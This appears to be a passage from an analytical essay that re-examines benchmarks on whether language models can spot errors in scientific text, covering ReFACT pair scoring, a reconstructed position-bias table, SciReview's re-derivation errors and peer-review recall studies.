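A pair contains everything that a single answer does, and the difference between the two versions shows where the error must be. A model could even judge the two answers separately, choose the one it considers true, and toss a coin if the verdicts match. Let x be the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right, and t the share in which the verdicts match, so that one is right and one wrong. This method's accuracy on pairs is x + t/2, the same as the model's accuracy on single answers, however the errors are distributed.

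With this method, GPT-4o would have scored 67 percent on pairs, but it actually scored 60. The corresponding figures were 71 and 56 percent for Gemma 3 27B, and 67 and 50 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. These models evidently had knowledge that they failed to use when they were given both answers together. Gemma 3 12B did better than the method would have, scoring 71 percent instead of 65. The data page omits this exception and gives the range for pairs as 48 to 60 percent.

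The paper emphasizes the fall in GPT-4o's F1, from 0.67 on single answers to 0.53 on pairs. Part of that fall comes from the metric. Each pair has exactly one false answer and the model rejects exactly one, so precision, recall and F1 for spotting the false answer should all equal accuracy. GPT-4o's were 0.73, 0.59 and 0.53, and its accuracy was 0.60. This can happen if the researchers calculated separate scores for "answer A is correct" and "answer B is correct" and averaged them. In that case, the low F1 suggests that the model tended to choose the answer in one position.

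The following counts, reconstructed for 100 pairs, come within about a point of all four published figures:

| | Model chose its usual position | Model chose the other position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the usual position | 49 | 1 |
| Correct answer in the other position | 39 | 11 |

On this reconstruction, GPT-4o chose the same position 88 percent of the time. A model that does this could score at most 62 percent, regardless of its scientific knowledge. When GPT-4o chose a different position, it was right 11 times out of 12. Its preference for one position would then explain nearly all of its poor result.

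The F1 scores of the five smallest models seem to have a different problem. Gemma 3 12B chose correctly in 71 percent of pairs, but its F1 was about two thirds of that, at 0.48. This would happen if the average included a third category with no correct answers, such as unreadable replies. Accuracy is therefore the safer measure for pairs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models compared the answers superficially or trusted whichever sounded coherent, but they tested neither idea. They randomized the order of the answers so that a preference for one position wouldn't favor the correct answer, but such a preference could still lower the score. To measure it, they would have to show each pair in both orders. Bao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 favored the first of two tables or figures, and they recommend asking in both orders and accepting the choice only if it stays the same.

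Scoring each version alone avoids the problem of order. On SciClaimEval, Bao and colleagues had several models score how well each version of the evidence supported a claim, then labeled the higher-scoring version "supported" and the other "refuted". The share of pairs with both labels correct rose from 72.2 to 93.5 percent. Some of that gain was automatic, since the rule prevents both versions from getting the same label. But the models' scores often ranked the two versions correctly even when their separate verdicts were not both correct.

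BrainBench also scores each version alone by its perplexity, and models no larger than some of those tested in ReFACT did well on it. Wang and colleagues didn't try this. Their closest test used SelfCheckGPT, which looks for signs of uncertainty in a model's own output, on single answers with Gemma 3 27B. It barely beat chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But that figure comes from comparing answers to different questions, which vary in many ways besides whether they are true. Measuring the perplexity of both versions of each ReFACT answer with the same open models would show how much of the difficulty comes from prompting.

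### SciReview: errors that require re-deriving the argument

A model with enough stored knowledge could correct many ReFACT errors by recalling the right term. *SciReview*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, was designed to rule this out. Experts wrote research-level passages in science, engineering, technology and mathematics, then inserted a few errors that sound plausible in context but change the scientific conclusion. Each error also had to be one that a reader could find only by working through the passage's own reasoning.

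In an invented example, a passage states that deaths in a trial were spread evenly over a year and that a drug halved them in the first month but had no effect afterwards. It concludes that the drug halved deaths over the year. Each sentence reads well, and no textbook contains the answer. To find the error, a reader has to calculate that half of one month's deaths is 1/24 of the year's, or about 4 percent. In the earlier claims with a false detail, by contrast, a model could sometimes find the error by checking one line of the source.

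The rules exclude three kinds of error:

- Lookup errors, such as a wrong value for a physical constant, which a model could correct from memory.
- Unsupported assertions, which a reader can't check against anything in the passage.
- Rewritten definitions that leave the passage consistent, so that working through it reveals no conflict.

A companion paper on *SciReview* also requires that errors leave the passage internally coherent, presumably because a reader could notice a break in coherence without redoing the reasoning.

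None of the three models tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, found every error in more than one passage. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, with an average recall of 62 percent. When any false alarm reduced a run's score to zero, GPT-5.4 fell to 10 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45 percent. If GPT-5.4's recall was about the same in runs with and without false alarms, only about 16 percent of its runs (10/62) had none.

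The makers suggest that high recall can come from matching surface patterns rather than from careful re-derivation. The results are consistent with this, but they would also fit a model that reasons well and reports every doubt it has. The penalty is also severe, since a human reviewer who raised four good objections and one bad one would score zero. The makers selected errors partly by how many frontier models missed them, so recall might be higher on errors chosen at random.

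Another test shows how much recall can depend on the number of objections a model raises. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked models to review them. GPT-5.4 caught 60 of the errors with 421 comments, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42 with 203. That is about 14 errors per 100 comments for GPT-5.4 and 21 for Gemini. Nobody checked whether the remaining comments identified real flaws in the original papers or were false alarms.

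Every system missed the same seven planted errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system mentioned that it was missing. ReFACT can't test for this kind of error, because the models it tests always have a wrong word or sentence to find.

### How much newer models have improved

Nobody appears to have published ReFACT scores for the models of late 2026. The best substitute is a company's own benchmark, BGPT's *Can AI read science honestly?* (2026), which includes multiple-choice questions where a model must pick out a faithful summary of a study from subtly distorted ones. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the nine models tested on ReFACT, answered 54 percent of these questions correctly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra Pro answered 97 percent of the same questions correctly, and Claude Opus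 5.5 answered 82 percent correctly.

Models may be able to work out some of the answers from the options alone. In a later pilot with 24 other questions, BGPT withheld the evidence from the papers, and 25 models were still right 65 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. But Llama 3.3 70B had access to such clues too, so they can't easily explain a gain of 43 points. That gain and the near-perfect comparisons on SciClaimEval suggest that the best models no longer have much trouble choosing between a true and a false version.

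Judging a text alone is even harder. When BGPT's models rated the soundness of individual studies, GPT-6.2 Astra Pro rated the sound study higher in 82 percent of possible pairings of a sound study with a flawed one. It was also overconfident, and its stated probabilities were no more useful than a constant guess.

Models have also become better at locating errors, though the tests differ too much to measure the improvement. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) used real errors that authors had acknowledged or that had led to retractions, and OpenAI's o3 found roughly a fifth of them. *FLAWS* (2025) used inserted errors, and GPT-5 located 39.1 percent of them when allowed ten guesses per paper. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of Litvak's 100 errors. The best system in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found 71.6 percent of the errors planted in papers from eight fields.

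A perfect score may not be possible on tests like these. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports a manual check of 40 of its planted errors, in which 33 were judged valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. A model that correctly did not flag the last two would lose points.
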